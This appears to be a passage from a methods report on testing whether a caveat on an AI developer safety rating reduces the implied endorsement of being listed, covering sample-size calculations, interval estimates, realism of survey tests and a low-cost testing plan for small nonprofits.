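Four groups therefore need about 3,080 people. Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 700 per group to detect an effect of 0.15 standard deviations, which is nearly the same target. Detecting an effect half as large would take four times as many people. If a quarter of participants are likely to drop out before the two-week follow-up, the rater should start with about 1,030 per group.

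The share undone is less certain than the table makes it look, because it combines three averages that each have some error. With s for the share undone and n for the number of people per group, a standard approximation is:

standard error of s = (standard deviation / listing effect) × √(2 × (1 − s + s²) / n)

The standard error here is (1.4 / 0.6) × √(2 × 0.778 / 770), or about 0.105, so the 95% interval is 0.33 ± 1.96 × 0.105, or 0.13 to 0.54. The caveat almost certainly undoes some of the listing effect, but the share could be anywhere from about an eighth to slightly more than half.

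The rater could require the whole interval to be above 0.5. With 770 people per group, the measured share would then have to be at least about 0.71, so a caveat that truly undoes 0.7 of the effect would fail about half the time. Giving that caveat an 80% chance of passing would take about 1,700 people per group.

A limit on the rise that remains after the caveat is easier to explain and still works when the listing effect is small. In the example, people who saw the caveat still rated the developer 0.4 points higher than people who didn't see the developer listed, with an interval from 0.26 to 0.54. If the rater had decided that the developer's grade justified a rise of at most 0.2 points, the caveat would clearly fail. For a developer with an unimpressive grade, the limit could be zero.

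The rater can also check that readers still understand what the rating shows when the caveat is included. It can ask them which developer ranked first and require about as many correct answers with the caveat as without it.

A rater may want to test five wordings and publish the one that scores best. Luck will probably have raised that score, so the rater should test the wording again on new people before relying on the result.

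### How a test can mislead the rater

People in an experiment pay more attention than ordinary readers. Ibrahim and colleagues kept their banner on screen throughout the conversation, and Pfeuffer's participants had to look at each product for four seconds before answering. A rater can make its test more realistic by putting the scorecard inside a news story or a copy of its own website, and by letting people leave the page at any time.

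The test should also include careless readers in its main result, because the rating's real audience will include them. In the second T-shirt experiment, 8% of all shoppers who typed out the disclaimer were still confused, compared with 3% of those who also passed an attention check.

Another weakness of the test is that it relies on what people say they would do, which can differ from what they actually do. Profound's *Platform choice, privacy and task allocation in the consumer AI assistant market* reports that more than 80% of users worry about how AI companies use their data, but only 18% have ever paid for better privacy protection. Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers for *The Trust Paradox* and found that they deeply distrusted AI leaderboards but still used them as rough guides. A rater could add a small real choice at the end of the test,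 such as letting participants pick which developer's assistant will answer one of their questions.

A test on the general public may not predict how experts respond. There is little evidence that experts need a caveat less. Pfeuffer's participants reacted more strongly to both good and bad labels if they thought they knew a lot about AI, and the Schering survey suggests that doctors and pharmacists miss footnotes just as other people do. Experts may also never see the page. Seven of the eight researchers whom Sadeghi and colleagues interviewed chose AI models mainly on their peers' recommendations, and five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. For readers like these, the rater could test a two-sentence summary like one a colleague might send.

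Famous developers raise a different problem, because many people already have a settled view of a company like OpenAI, and a listing may hardly move it. The studies by Pfeuffer and by De Almeida and colleagues used invented products, so participants had no prior opinion of them. If the listing effect were only 0.1 points, then with 770 people per group, the interval for the share of that effect the caveat undoes would run from below 0 to above 1. The rater should test one famous developer and one obscure one and report the results separately, because the average could look acceptable even if the caveat failed for the obscure one.

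### A cheaper version for a small organisation

At the $12 an hour that Ibrahim and colleagues paid, the full test would cost about $3,080 for five minutes from each of 3,080 people, plus the recruitment platform's fees and the cost of the follow-up. A small nonprofit can learn a lot for less.

The rater can start with 15 people from its real audience. Someone shows each of them the page for 30 seconds, takes it away and asks what they learned about the top-ranked developer. If one in five readers misunderstands the caveat in a particular way, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 15 will. The rater can then rewrite the caveat and test it on new people.

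After that, it can run an online survey of 200 people, half of whom see the caveat. A hundred people per group gives a slightly over 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 40% in the share who think the rater approves of the developer. Beebe and colleagues used groups of about this size. But the survey can't measure what share of the implied endorsement the caveat undoes, because nobody sees the page without the developer. It would also have only about a one in six chance of detecting a 0.2-point change in perceived safety, so a null result on that question would be very weak evidence that the caveat has no effect.

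With a small sample, it is better to ask a plain question about the rater's opinion. For the AI Safety Index, the question could be "Does the Future of Life Institute think Anthropic is safe enough?", which tests whether people can tell the safest company from a safe one. The correct answer is no, and the institute could require 80% of the people who see the caveat to get it right.

The organisation should publish the result even if the caveat fails. Nobody seems to have published a test of this kind, so even a test with 200 people would give other raters better evidence than food labels do.
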